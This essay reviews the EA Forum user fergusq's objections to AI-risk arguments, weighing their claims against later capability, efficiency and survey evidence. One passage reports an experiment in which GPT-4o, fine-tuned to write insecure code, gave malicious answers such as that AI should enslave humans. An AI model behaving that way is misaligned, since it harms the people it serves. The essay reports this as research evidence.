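# fergusq's objections to how effective altruists argue about AI risk

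## The account and the 2022 post

The user fergusq published "Reasons for my negative feelings towards the AI risk discussion" on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. In it, fergusq argues that dangerous artificial intelligence is not near, that nobody can test the claims about it, and that too little proper science supports them. fergusq has kept making the case since, in two longer posts and a number of comments, some from 2026. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about what a movement devoted to effective charity should spend its money and attention on.

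### Effective altruism and AI risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with limited resources. Its members meet in local groups and online, and the EA Forum is their main public discussion site. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how prominently a piece appears. Below certain thresholds, karma also affects how often the author may post.

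Effective altruists call a broad problem that they might work on or fund, such as global health or AI risk, a cause area. Many of them compare cause areas with the ITN framework, which asks how important a problem is, how tractable it is (whether work on it helps) and how neglected it is (how little others do about it). In the framework's quantitative form these become three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

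The last factor stands for neglectedness. An extra dollar increases spending by a much larger percentage when people spend little on a problem than when they spend billions. Since the factors multiply, spending on an enormous problem can still be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to make progress on it. fergusq accepts the framework and uses it to argue against prioritizing AI risk, which they consider neither neglected nor tractable.

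Existential risk from AI ("AI risk") is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The worry usually concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human. Many people expect ASI to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level general ability. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Y Chappell (2026) gives a deliberately minimal case for taking the risk seriously. He argues that nothing in principle prevents ASI, that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of it within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive its arrival. He concludes that even a 1% chance of building such a technology within a decade is enough to call for urgent research and precautions.

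Many effective altruists add the long-termist premise that the long-run future deserves priority. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, so on this view even a slight reduction in the risk is worth a great deal. Near-termists give priority to people alive now. Chappell's argument works without the long-termist premise, because a catastrophe within ten years would harm people who are already alive.

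Large donors also took up the cause. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, an article hostile to the movement, reports that EA's main funder, Open Philanthropy, made AI safety a priority area in 2016, and that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours declared existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem. According to the magazine 34th Street (2026), the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz dedicated billions to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The magazine describes the people who live frugally and give most of their money to the global poor as a sort of old guard within EA. fergusq sympathises with that older wing.

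### What fergusq complains of

Everything public about fergusq comes from their own writing. They live in Finland and belonged to a local EA chapter from the time a group of friends founded it. By 2022 they had studied language models in projects at university and at their workplace, a language technology company. In later comments they say that computational creativity is one of their research areas and that they have reviewed computer science papers.

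The 2022 post opens with fergusq's friends, who rearranged their whole lives to fit the movement, while fergusq went to meetings semi-regularly at first and then stopped. fergusq writes that a major cause of the estrangement was that some of these friends believed AI to be an existential risk. It sometimes seemed to fergusq that the friends had given up the core idea of EA for "incoherent science fiction stories", and that they acted more like a cult than a charity, a comparison for which fergusq names Scientology. fergusq immediately adds that they do not mean to insult anyone and might be wrong, and that they are raising the matter because they believe many others feel the same and that it could damage EA's public image.

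fergusq returns to the comparison later in the post. They had asked someone who worked on AI safety why their company did not publish its research scientifically. Some of the answers were that the scientific community would not understand the work, that a small group could do it more easily, and that publication would be dangerous. This sounded to fergusq like secret knowledge for the enlightened. In 2024 they wrote that cults often use predictions of apocalypse to control people, and that a writer who sincerely expects superintelligence should avoid sounding like a cult.

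This is weak evidence that AI safety circles work like a cult. fergusq stopped attending, still calls the people involved friends, and reports no pressure to come back, only demands to justify their scepticism. The charge of secrecy is more serious, but it rests on one conversation. fergusq concedes that the answers may represent only a small group, but blames the wider movement for accepting the lack of scientific study. The cult comparison is better read as a description of how the movement looked to a sympathetic person on its edge.

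Most of the post consists of fergusq's objections. They had seen no sign, in their own work with language models or in the studies they had read, that AI was moving toward the agency and awareness an ASI would need. They considered the statement "AI is an existential risk" unfalsifiable, because nobody can prove that something will not exist in the future. They also found surprisingly little peer-reviewed research on the subject, and most of the university researchers they had met were hostile to it.

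fergusq ends with a proposal. They still believed in effective charities, and the mixture of ideas they found rational with ideas they found irrational was alienating them from the whole movement. EA should therefore separate its near-termist and long-termist branches as "clearly different ideologies with different basic beliefs". In a reply under the post they granted that AI carries some risk and deserves some thought and research, but held that EA was the wrong platform for discussing it.

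fergusq and their friends disagree mainly about facts, namely how close dangerous AI is and whether anyone can do anything useful about it now. The proposed split between near-termists and long-termists does not quite fit this disagreement, because those groups differ over how much weight to give future people. Someone who cares only about people alive today but accepts Chappell's 1% would belong to the near-termist branch and still talk about AI.

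Others have shared the feeling behind the proposal. In April 2025 Yarrow Bouchard wrote in *Yarrow's Quick takes*, her thread of short posts on the Forum, that her heart was no longer in EA. She missed the movement of about 2015, when global poverty came first, animal welfare second, and AGI was a marginal concern. AGI was one of her many grievances, which also included sexual harassment, racism and the influence of the rationalist website LessWrong. David Mathers, another user, answered that she should distinguish the community from its spending. He agreed that the community and its leaders had become more focused on AI, but was very uncertain whether effective altruists were spending less on animal welfare and global health than in 2015 or 2018. fergusq's 2022 complaint was also about the community, so it can be fair even if the older causes have lost no money.

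### Hyvärinen's similar account

fergusq points to Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's post "How I failed to form views on AI safety" for a description of similar feelings. Hyvärinen introduces herself on the Forum as a volunteer at EA Finland and a professional data scientist who is confused about AI safety. In the post, she describes avoiding the question for several years, then trying in earnest to answer it by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and taking an introductory course on AGI safety.

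Hyvärinen's writing overlaps most with fergusq's where she describes her job. At work, AI was neat but very limited, and it needed training data and interfaces. In EA discussions it was powerful and dangerous, and nobody seemed to ask where the data came from. For a time she thought "AI" had become two words with a common origin. fergusq draws nearly the same contrast between the AI they know from work, which "hardly even works", and the AI of EA conversation, a disembodied being independent of humans. Hyvärinen gave up the strict version of her theory when she saw an advertisement for a machine learning bootcamp for AI safety enthusiasts, whose programme sounded a lot like her daily work.

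Unlike fergusq, who came out of the experience with a settled disagreement, Hyvärinen still had no coherent opinion, and she looked for part of the reason in herself. She noticed that she was afraid of concluding that AI risk did not matter, and that in discussions she slipped into a more agreeable persona whose views were not quite her own. Her account supports fergusq's claim that other people with practical experience of AI felt out of place in these conversations, but it gives less support to the conclusion that people worried about AI risk were wrong.

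### Later writing

fergusq returned to the subject several times:

- 2024: a long response to "Situational Awareness", the book-length manuscript in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that AGI was imminent. Aschenbrenner released it on 4 June 2024, as Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, notes. fergusq wrote the response for the EA Forum and, when a reader asked, also linked it on LessWrong as *Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness*.
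- 9 to 12 January 2026: an exchange with Chappell and then Mathers beneath Chappell's post, which had asked people who rejected its conclusion to say which premise they denied.
- Later in January 2026: *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post against arguments for the early arrival of AGI that rely on stories or improvised forecasting models. fergusq links to the 2022 post in it and calls that post still relevant. They added a clarification on 29 January.
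- 9 June 2026: a comment in Bouchard's thread, where she had offered bets against rapid AI progress. fergusq defended betting over short-selling shares, on the ground that an expert in AI need not have the skills to time a market.
- Undated: a late reply under the 2022 post to a reader who asked whether recent developments had changed their beliefs. fergusq answered that their opinions were "mostly the same".

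### How the Forum received them

The replies in 2022 were polite. A commenter who had also once been sceptical described being surprised by how much mainstream support AI safety concerns had received, gave references, and said it was plainly wrong to think that all respected AI researchers found the idea laughable. fergusq thanked them, promised to read the material, and asked for research that estimated the risk or forecast AI progress, since work without probabilities would not settle whether the threat mattered. In response, fergusq was referred to Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, told that some scepticism is healthy, and offered a private conversation. fergusq's late reply does not return to any of these references.

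Reactions to the 2024 response were more mixed. One reader called it superbly reasoned. Another objected to a phrase in it but admitted they hadn't read the essay. On LessWrong, a critic complained that fergusq had attacked the "vibes" of Aschenbrenner's text without arguing that AGI was far away.

By 2026 fergusq was describing the Forum much more negatively. They wrote that the quality of discussion was very low and that people who seemed not to have read their posts got many upvotes for bad-faith replies. Their example was the most upvoted comment on the January post about evidence. The commenter pointed out that fergusq demanded academic consensus from forecasting models while citing only two blog posts against one of them, and called the passage itself a narrative argument. fergusq had defined a narrative argument as one that takes the form of a story, parable or extended metaphor, and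 protested that their text contained no story. They thought the commenter was quite likely acting in bad faith. The commenter replied that the post did have narrative-like qualities and that fergusq was misrepresenting the comment.

The commenter had more of a point than fergusq acknowledged. fergusq had argued against improvised models largely by comparing them to the way local politicians adjust railway budgets, which comes close to an extended metaphor by fergusq's own definition. The label is still a stretch, but the exchange can be explained without assuming bad faith.

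Forum readers did not consistently vote fergusq down. In the exchange with Chappell, fergusq's opening comment had +23 karma, against +13 for the post it criticised and +5 for Chappell's first answer. The Forum also has a topic page for such writing, *AI risk skepticism*, which lists Katja Grace's October 2022 counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk with 287 points.

fergusq made these complaints in a thread about Bouchard, whom the moderators had limited to two comments a week since January 2026. She had already objected in December 2025 to the Forum's automatic limits, which can hold an established user to one comment a day after a few unpopular comments. Her argument was that readers use downvotes to express disagreement, so that the system discourages dissent. The January limit was a different matter, a deliberate decision by the moderators. Bouchard took it to be largely an editorial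 choice about how much debate and criticism they wanted on the site.

Toby Tremlett, one of the moderators, rejected that account. He said the moderators had acted because of the way Bouchard disagreed with people. He cited repeated snarky comments and long, unproductive disputes, which he blamed mostly on overly literal readings and excess defensiveness. He said the amount she wrote was also a factor. He recalled that she had once written almost a fifth of all the words on the Forum in a week, and he thought it unfair to expect others to keep up. Bouchard answered that she had stayed polite when insulted and had asked for examples of bad comments but received none.

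fergusq granted that Bouchard had at times been quite confrontational. They doubted all the same that the decision was impartial, since worse comments appeared on the Forum all the time, and they asked for more openness about such decisions. At least one other user who disagreed with Bouchard about AI also thought the penalty unjustified. Without the comments Tremlett had in mind, an outsider cannot tell whether he or Bouchard describes her conduct more accurately, so the case is weak evidence that the Forum punishes scepticism as such. fergusq reports no limit on their own account. The request for openness has a firmer basis: the Forum had stopped announcing such decisions publicly, and Tremlett said he would ask the other moderators about starting again.

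## Whether dangerously capable AI is likely soon

fergusq has given several reasons over the years for thinking that dangerous AI is not near. In 2022 they relied mostly on their own impression of the technology, and later they named particular abilities that AI lacked. Most of these claims are specific enough to check against what AI could do by the end of 2026.

### fergusq's case

In 2022 fergusq granted that a new model occasionally did something incredible, but saw no progress towards agency or awareness. They didn't define either word, and there is no agreed way to measure awareness. Agency is easier to study if it means pursuing a goal through many steps without help.

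Aschenbrenner had compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to a preschooler and the later GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. In a 2024 response, fergusq objected that a preschooler's intelligence lies in what the child can learn. A preschooler learns to handle complex social situations, use arbitrary tools, make crafts and play sports in the same few years, and may eventually become an AI researcher. GPT-2 could not plan its own learning, collect training data or set up a training run. GPT-4 sometimes seemed to do such things, but fergusq thought it could not tell what it knew from what it did not know, and so had nothing to base a plan on.

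fergusq calls the missing ability learning-planning: assessing one's own abilities and efficiently learning the missing ones in a targeted way. They treat it as the test of AGI. An AI at the level of a preschooler would pass despite knowing very little, while a system that beat experts at most tasks but could not learn new ones would fail. Many other writers define AGI by performance. One definition that fergusq quotes and rejects requires a system to match any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

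fergusq largely assumes that AI cannot threaten humanity without learning-planning, and the argument depends on this premise. Learning-planning is a reasonable account of general intelligence, but it is less clearly a requirement for danger. A model that learned nothing after its release could still be dangerous if its training had already made it capable enough. Developers also keep releasing new models, so abilities can rise from one to the next even if no single model learns after release.

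In the undated late reply under the 2022 post, fergusq added that companies were using exponentially more computing power without a matching increase in capabilities, whereas real algorithmic progress would let them achieve more with less. They also thought creative writing had stalled and that some models had even got worse at it. They consider strong creativity one of the key requirements for AGI. fergusq accepted that coding and mathematics were exceptions. A computer can check many of the answers automatically, so developers can train a model on these skills without a collection of human-written examples. A computer can't grade stories this way, and good human writing is expensive and, according to fergusq, has run out.

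In January 2026, commenting on Chappell's post, fergusq argued that the chance of ASI appearing in any given decade is "way less than 1%". Only evidence could raise that starting estimate, and they saw little or none. They argued that neural networks, language models and the main methods for training them are all old ideas, and counted only one major innovation in the past decade, the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

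They backed this up with an example from the 1840s. Luigi Menabrea had described the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and suggested that it might carry out "the conceptions of intelligence". Ada Lovelace, who translated his text in 1843, warned in her notes against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. Computing must have seemed to both of them to be advancing incredibly fast, fergusq wrote, yet the first general-purpose digital computer, ENIAC, came only in 1945. On this argument, fast early progress in a field is a poor guide to its future.

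The story is a fair warning against extrapolating from excitement, but it doesn't support a prior far below 1%. The computer arrived about ten decades after Lovelace wrote. If its chance of arriving had been a constant 1% per decade, the probability of it arriving that soon would have been only about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). A single hand-picked case cannot establish a rate, but this one fits a prior of around 10% per decade much better than fergusq's.

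### The replies of January 2026

Chappell replied that ASI was much more likely in a decade that had already seen extraordinary, surprising progress, and in which a fair number of experts took the possibility seriously, than in an arbitrary decade. He asked readers to imagine a list, drawn up at the end of history, of the 100 greatest breakthrough periods in computer science before ASI. He did not find it credible to deny that the present would be on it. He seems to imply that, if ASI is about equally likely to follow any of those periods, there is already a roughly 1% chance that it will follow the present one.

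He also stressed that "over 1%" is a very different claim from "will happen". Lovelace and Menabrea could have thought their own time had unusually good odds of continued rapid progress and still been 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle. fergusq accepted that the two should have allowed a credible chance of rapid progress, but replied that ASI would be the most extreme progress imaginable and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. For fergusq, the question was whether current technology was relevant to ASI. They judged that it was not, that ASI needed something else entirely, and that the probability of discovering what it needed now was low.

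David Mathers agreed with fergusq that AGI would probably not arrive within ten years, but thought fergusq was too confident. He wrote that anyone can misjudge an argument, so people should allow some chance that credible people who disagree with them are right. fergusq called this an appeal to authority and said that people should evaluate arguments, not the people who make them. Mathers replied that people can question an expert, and even disagree overall, while still moving their estimate somewhat towards the expert's.

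Mathers has the stronger argument here. Expert opinion can matter even as weak evidence when the dispute is over whether a probability is 0.1% or 1%. fergusq also relied on expert opinion later in the same thread. They cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling would not be enough to produce AGI, in response to a 2024 paper by Dung which said that further scaling would arguably do so. The survey is evidence against Dung's claim, but it doesn't support a probability below 1%, because an expert who expects scaling to fall short may still expect somebody to find the missing idea within a decade.

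Bouchard raised the harder question of who counts as an expert. He pointed out in the thread that climate scientists form an expert community and believers in alien UFOs do not, however much time the believers have spent on the subject. Mathers answered that he meant prominent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and that even the well-known sceptics Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus gave estimates of roughly ten to twenty years. AGI also conflicts with no known law of physics. He roughly calculated that a 25% chance of AGI within a century, spread evenly, is 2.5% per decade, and that a fifth of that is still 0.5%, which he thought worth worrying about. He admitted that 25% might be far too high.

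fergusq's best point against deference was about motive. A company that may go bankrupt if it fails to deliver AGI will say that AGI is close whatever its leaders believe. Nor did fergusq trust investors to see through this. Those they had met mostly did not understand the technology, and they mentioned Lovable, a Swedish startup valued at $6.6 billion whose product runs on another company's language model. Mathers found it somewhat plausible that the companies had fooled investors, but thought it relatively hard to raise large sums, under heavy scrutiny, for something that obviously won't work. The incentive is a good reason to discount what AI companies say about AGI. It applies much less to academics, and less still to LeCun and Marcus, who are known for doubting the hype.

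A calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Let *p* be the probability that current methods matter for ASI, *q* the chance of ASI within the decade if they do, and *r* the chance if they do not. Then:

chance of ASI within the decade = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Purely for illustration, set *p* and *q* at 10% each and *r* at zero. The result is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. So a person who is 90% sure that current methods are a dead end, and 90% sure that they would need more than ten years even if they were not, already reaches Chappell's threshold. To bring the total down to 0.1% with the same *q*, *p* has to fall to 1%. Since fergusq made everything depend on whether current technology is relevant, *p* is the factor they must put near zero. They also need *r* to stay near zero, because the missing idea could come from somewhere else. (They held separately that AI safety would be a poor use of EA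 money even at 1%.)

### Agency and ordinary work

Later evidence counts most against fergusq's doubt about agency. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from the month of the exchange with Chappell, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about its updated estimate, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. fergusq may have described the models of 2022 correctly, but was wrong about what to expect in the following years.

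METR's tasks lean towards software, which fergusq treats as an exception. The Remote Labor Index tests their view better because it covers many kinds of work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, including 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, animation and audio production. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent's acceptance rate was 2.5% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

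Part of the rise came from better setups around the models. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client and sent back unsatisfactory work, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project while the other models had $50. These differences matter for comparing models, but they matter less for fergusq's claim, since a client does not care which part of the system did the work. Now that the figure is 41.3%, the claim that AI at work "hardly even works" is no longer plausible.

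AI is still some way from replacing an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. This fits fergusq's suspicion that test scores exaggerate usefulness at work, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that there has been no relevant progress.

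### Efficiency

fergusq's efficiency claim is wrong in its general form. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on them. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient in its use of computing power, and better models and training methods 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less computation than in 2019 for the same result.

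However, the breakdown supports fergusq's position. They asked for considerably more efficient training algorithms, and a 3.7-fold gain over six years is only about 25% a year. That matches their description of small gains without a breakthrough. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations bring little or no benefit in small training runs and much more in large ones, so the experiment probably understates progress at the largest scale.

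Newer data from OpenAI show a sharp change. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and developers measure the result with log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

Here *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the test text, and a lower score is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR post by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commenter from METR who thought that gains in compute efficiency, rather than more computing power, were a very large part of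 the acceleration in AI research.

The steep line may be a one-off catch-up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The test text also came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures mainly reflect performance on code, where fergusq had already conceded progress. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. That stage affects capability a great deal. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

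The top results are also still expensive. When Fable 5.2 took first place on a leading index of model intelligence, it needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times as much text as the median competitor (O'Shei 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). fergusq is right that part of developers' progress comes from using more computing power, even though the same amount of computing power now achieves much more than it used to.

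### Checkable skills and creativity

fergusq's explanation for uneven progress holds up fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the time that developers began to use reinforcement learning more heavily, but one of its four measures showed none. That measure was a coding test which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that progress there may not have sped up because recent training had not focused on such conditions.

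AI progress in mathematics has been much more than "incremental improvements". In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is. An AI model found the core algorithm with no human input. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. fergusq can reply that proofs fall under their exception for work a computer can check. But solving a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades takes some originality, so the gap between checkable skills and creative ones is narrower than fergusq supposed.

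The Remote Labor Index is more direct evidence that fergusq was wrong to infer that AI would not improve at work that is hard to grade by machine. They were right that such work is hard to grade. Design, animation and audio work have no automatic check. AI reviewers tried in place of human ones overrated GPT-5.5's results almost threefold, 新智元 reports, because judging such work means opening the files in the right software and inspecting them as a client would.

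The evidence on creative writing is inconclusive. fergusq gave no measurement for the decline they noticed, and a client's acceptance of an animation doesn't test literary originality. Franceschelli's doctoral thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Creativity*, partly supports the diagnosis. Franceschelli argues that current generative models are limited because they are trained only to imitate existing data as accurately as possible, and proposes reinforcement learning as a promising remedy because it can reward more varied behaviour. Researchers also disagree about what would count as success, and *On the Creativity of AI Agents* describes an intense debate over whether such systems can be truly creative.

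fergusq's account of checkable skills also has an awkward consequence for their own forecast. Finding a better training algorithm is itself a task with a measurable result: run the algorithm and see how well the model performs. AI should therefore improve at it comparatively quickly, and AI that is good at research raises the chance (*r* in the formula above) of finding the "something else entirely" that ASI may need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress in just these abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Lorica writes, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. The obstacle is cost. If many improvements show their worth only in very large training runs, then checking each candidate is expensive, for people and AI alike.

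### What would show learning-planning

Learning-planning is the part of fergusq's case that has held up best. An AI system learns continually if using it permanently changes what it can do, and fergusq called continual learning the most important missing capability. *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning* sets out the podcaster's similar view that the lack of it is a huge bottleneck and helps explain why companies struggle to get ordinary humanlike work out of language models. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a sceptical post on the EA Forum, lists it with data efficiency, generalization and three other problems, and says that language models have made no progress on any of them. That last claim is too strong, because an agent that cannot generalize at all would not satisfy clients on two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects.

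Some models have begun to show one component of learning-planning, recognizing what they don't know. In 2024 fergusq wrote that language models could not do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the firm's October results ranged from 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model could get a low rate by declining most questions, so the rate means little without the share of questions it answers correctly. Still, the spread shows that guessing is not a fixed property of language models. However, recognizing that one lacks a fact is much easier than recognizing that one lacks a skill.

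AI has also progressed at learning unfamiliar things. Claude Opus 5 easily took first place on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently agents learn new interactive environments, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. This is close to what fergusq had in mind with the preschooler, but it falls short of their definition because the test supplies what the agent has to learn, and a good result does not show that the agent would keep the skill afterwards.

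A convincing demonstration would start with a field that the developers had not trained the system for. The system would first predict which tasks in the field it would fail. It would then choose its own practice material, using about as much data and time as a human beginner needs, and take a test on new tasks. A second copy would practise on the same amount of randomly chosen material, to show whether the choice of material made a difference. Finally, the testers would clear the system's working memory and test it again some weeks later, both on the new field and on a sample of its old skills. Some forgetting would be acceptable, since people forget too. It is less clear whether learning stored in the system's own written notes should count. fergusq's definition has no requirement about where learning is stored, so a system that reliably taught itself new skills from its own notes would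 arguably meet it.

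## Whether the case for AI risk rests on evidence

fergusq's other long-running complaint is that the people worried about AI risk do not have proper evidence. In 2022 they meant that nobody could test the central claim and that few scientists had studied it. By 2026 they were mostly criticising the kinds of argument that people offered in place of evidence.

### Falsifiability

When fergusq told friends that current technology had no potential for catastrophe, the friends answered that somebody would eventually develop technology that did. fergusq could not refute this, and compared it to belief in God, which they could not disprove either. Someone who cannot rule out artificial superintelligence still does not know which precautions would help, just as someone who cannot rule out gods does not know which one to worship.

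The objection is correct about the statement "ASI will exist one day". A single ASI would prove it, but no number of years without one could disprove it. "ASI will exist by the end of 2035" can be checked on 1 January 2036, provided that people have agreed on what counts as ASI. fergusq's friends argued badly by leaving out the date, but Chappell's argument includes one.

It is harder to test a claim that an event has some probability of happening by a given date than a claim that it will happen by then. In a comment on Chappell's post, Bouchard argued that a 2% forecast of AGI within a decade is unfalsifiable. If the decade passes without AGI, the person who said 2% can claim to have been right, even though someone who said 0.002% would have expected the same outcome. If AGI does arrive, the person who said 2% can still defend the forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

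The outcome would still favour one forecaster over the other, and the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to it shows by how much:

- If AGI arrives: 0.02 / 0.00002 = 1,000 in favour of the 2% forecast.
- If it does not: 0.99998 / 0.98 ≈ 1.02 in favour of the 0.002% forecast.

Bouchard is nearly right about an uneventful decade, because it would give us almost no evidence about who had judged better. It would also barely test fergusq's own estimate of "way less than 1%". Scoring the same people on many questions with short deadlines is a better test.

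Bouchard also took up the comparison with religion, asking whether everyone should give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true, since its stakes are also very large and far more professors and scientists believe in it than in near-term AGI. Mathers replied that supernatural claims conflict fairly directly with a scientific worldview, while AGI does not. fergusq had already conceded this in 2022, when they wrote that ASI is physically possible and could in theory appear tomorrow. The remaining point of comparison, that we don't know which precautions would help, is an objection to funding safety work rather than to believing in the risk.

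In 2024 fergusq added a contrast with nuclear weapons. Physicists tested the theory of chain reactions by assembling a critical mass of uranium. Nobody can do the same for an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement that would turn AGI into ASI, because the technology does not exist. But researchers can test parts of the argument on existing models. In January 2026 the journal *Nature* published an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. The result supports one premise of the case for AI risk, that training can produce unintended tendencies, but it does not show how likely extinction is.

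### Publication and the universities

The AI safety researcher gave fergusq seven reasons why the researcher's company did not publish scientifically. Besides the three that sounded cult-like to fergusq, the researcher said that no suitable journals existed, peer review was too slow, experts had already evaluated the work, and credibility was not important. The complaint about slowness is common in machine learning, where people often read and cite papers before any journal or conference has accepted them. Indifference to credibility is much harder to defend, because the movement asks donors for money.

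fergusq's teachers pulled in the other direction. In one of the first lectures fergusq attended for their bachelor's thesis, the teacher explained how absurd the fear of AI was, and fergusq heard the same in later courses. Some people, they wrote, regarded AI risk as a kind of alternative medicine. Why trust friends in EA over respected researchers who said to stay away from them?

It was reasonable for a student to ask that, but the teachers were not typical of AI researchers. In the summer of 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) found that 69% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority. The respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable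 system pursuing a slightly wrong goal could do great harm. Only 4% said this was not a real problem, and 58% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. However, 40% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, which gives fergusq's teachers some support.

### What the surveys measure

fergusq cited the same survey. They reported a median probability of extinction of 5%, with a fifth of respondents at 0% and another fifth above 25%, and objected that the question had no time limit. An answer about all of the future, they argued, is no use for predicting events near enough to influence.

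The median is right. AI Impacts does not report the two-fifths figure for that question, but answers to a related one, about "extremely bad" long-run effects, were similarly spread out, with 25% of respondents giving 0% and 48% giving at least 10%. The numbers are also less reliable than fergusq suggested. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people and 738 (17%) replied. Each person received a random selection of questions, so only 149 answered the one on extinction. Another group gave a median of 10% for extinction caused by human inability to control AI, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. AI Impacts suggests that this was noise, or that a more vivid description made the event seem more probable.

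The newest large survey of researchers that included the same question is from 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses these answers as the benchmark for what researchers think.

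AI Impacts has partly dealt with the missing time limit. According to its *FAQ*, one version of the 2023 question asked about the next hundred years, and all three versions had medians of 5% or 10%. But a century is still far too long for fergusq's purpose. A 5% risk spread evenly over a hundred years is about 0.5% per decade, and the answers don't show whether respondents would spread it that way.

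Forecasts about smaller disasters can have shorter deadlines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But examples of such an outcome included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

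Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the extinction question, the mean answer was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are not a fair sample, and any survey that most people ignore may have a milder form of the same bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a different objection, that EA's preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from discrimination and other harms that AI causes now. This is a criticism of priorities, and the figures could be accurate even if it is right.

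The surveys are good evidence that worry about AI is common among AI researchers, but the respondents had no established method for estimating the risk, so their answers are poor evidence of how large it is.

### A request for probabilities

The commenter who listed mainstream support for AI safety in 2022 concluded that the worried researchers might be wrong, but probably not for a reason obvious to anyone with basic knowledge of AI, because they would have noticed it themselves. This is a fair answer to the claim that real scientists laugh at the subject.

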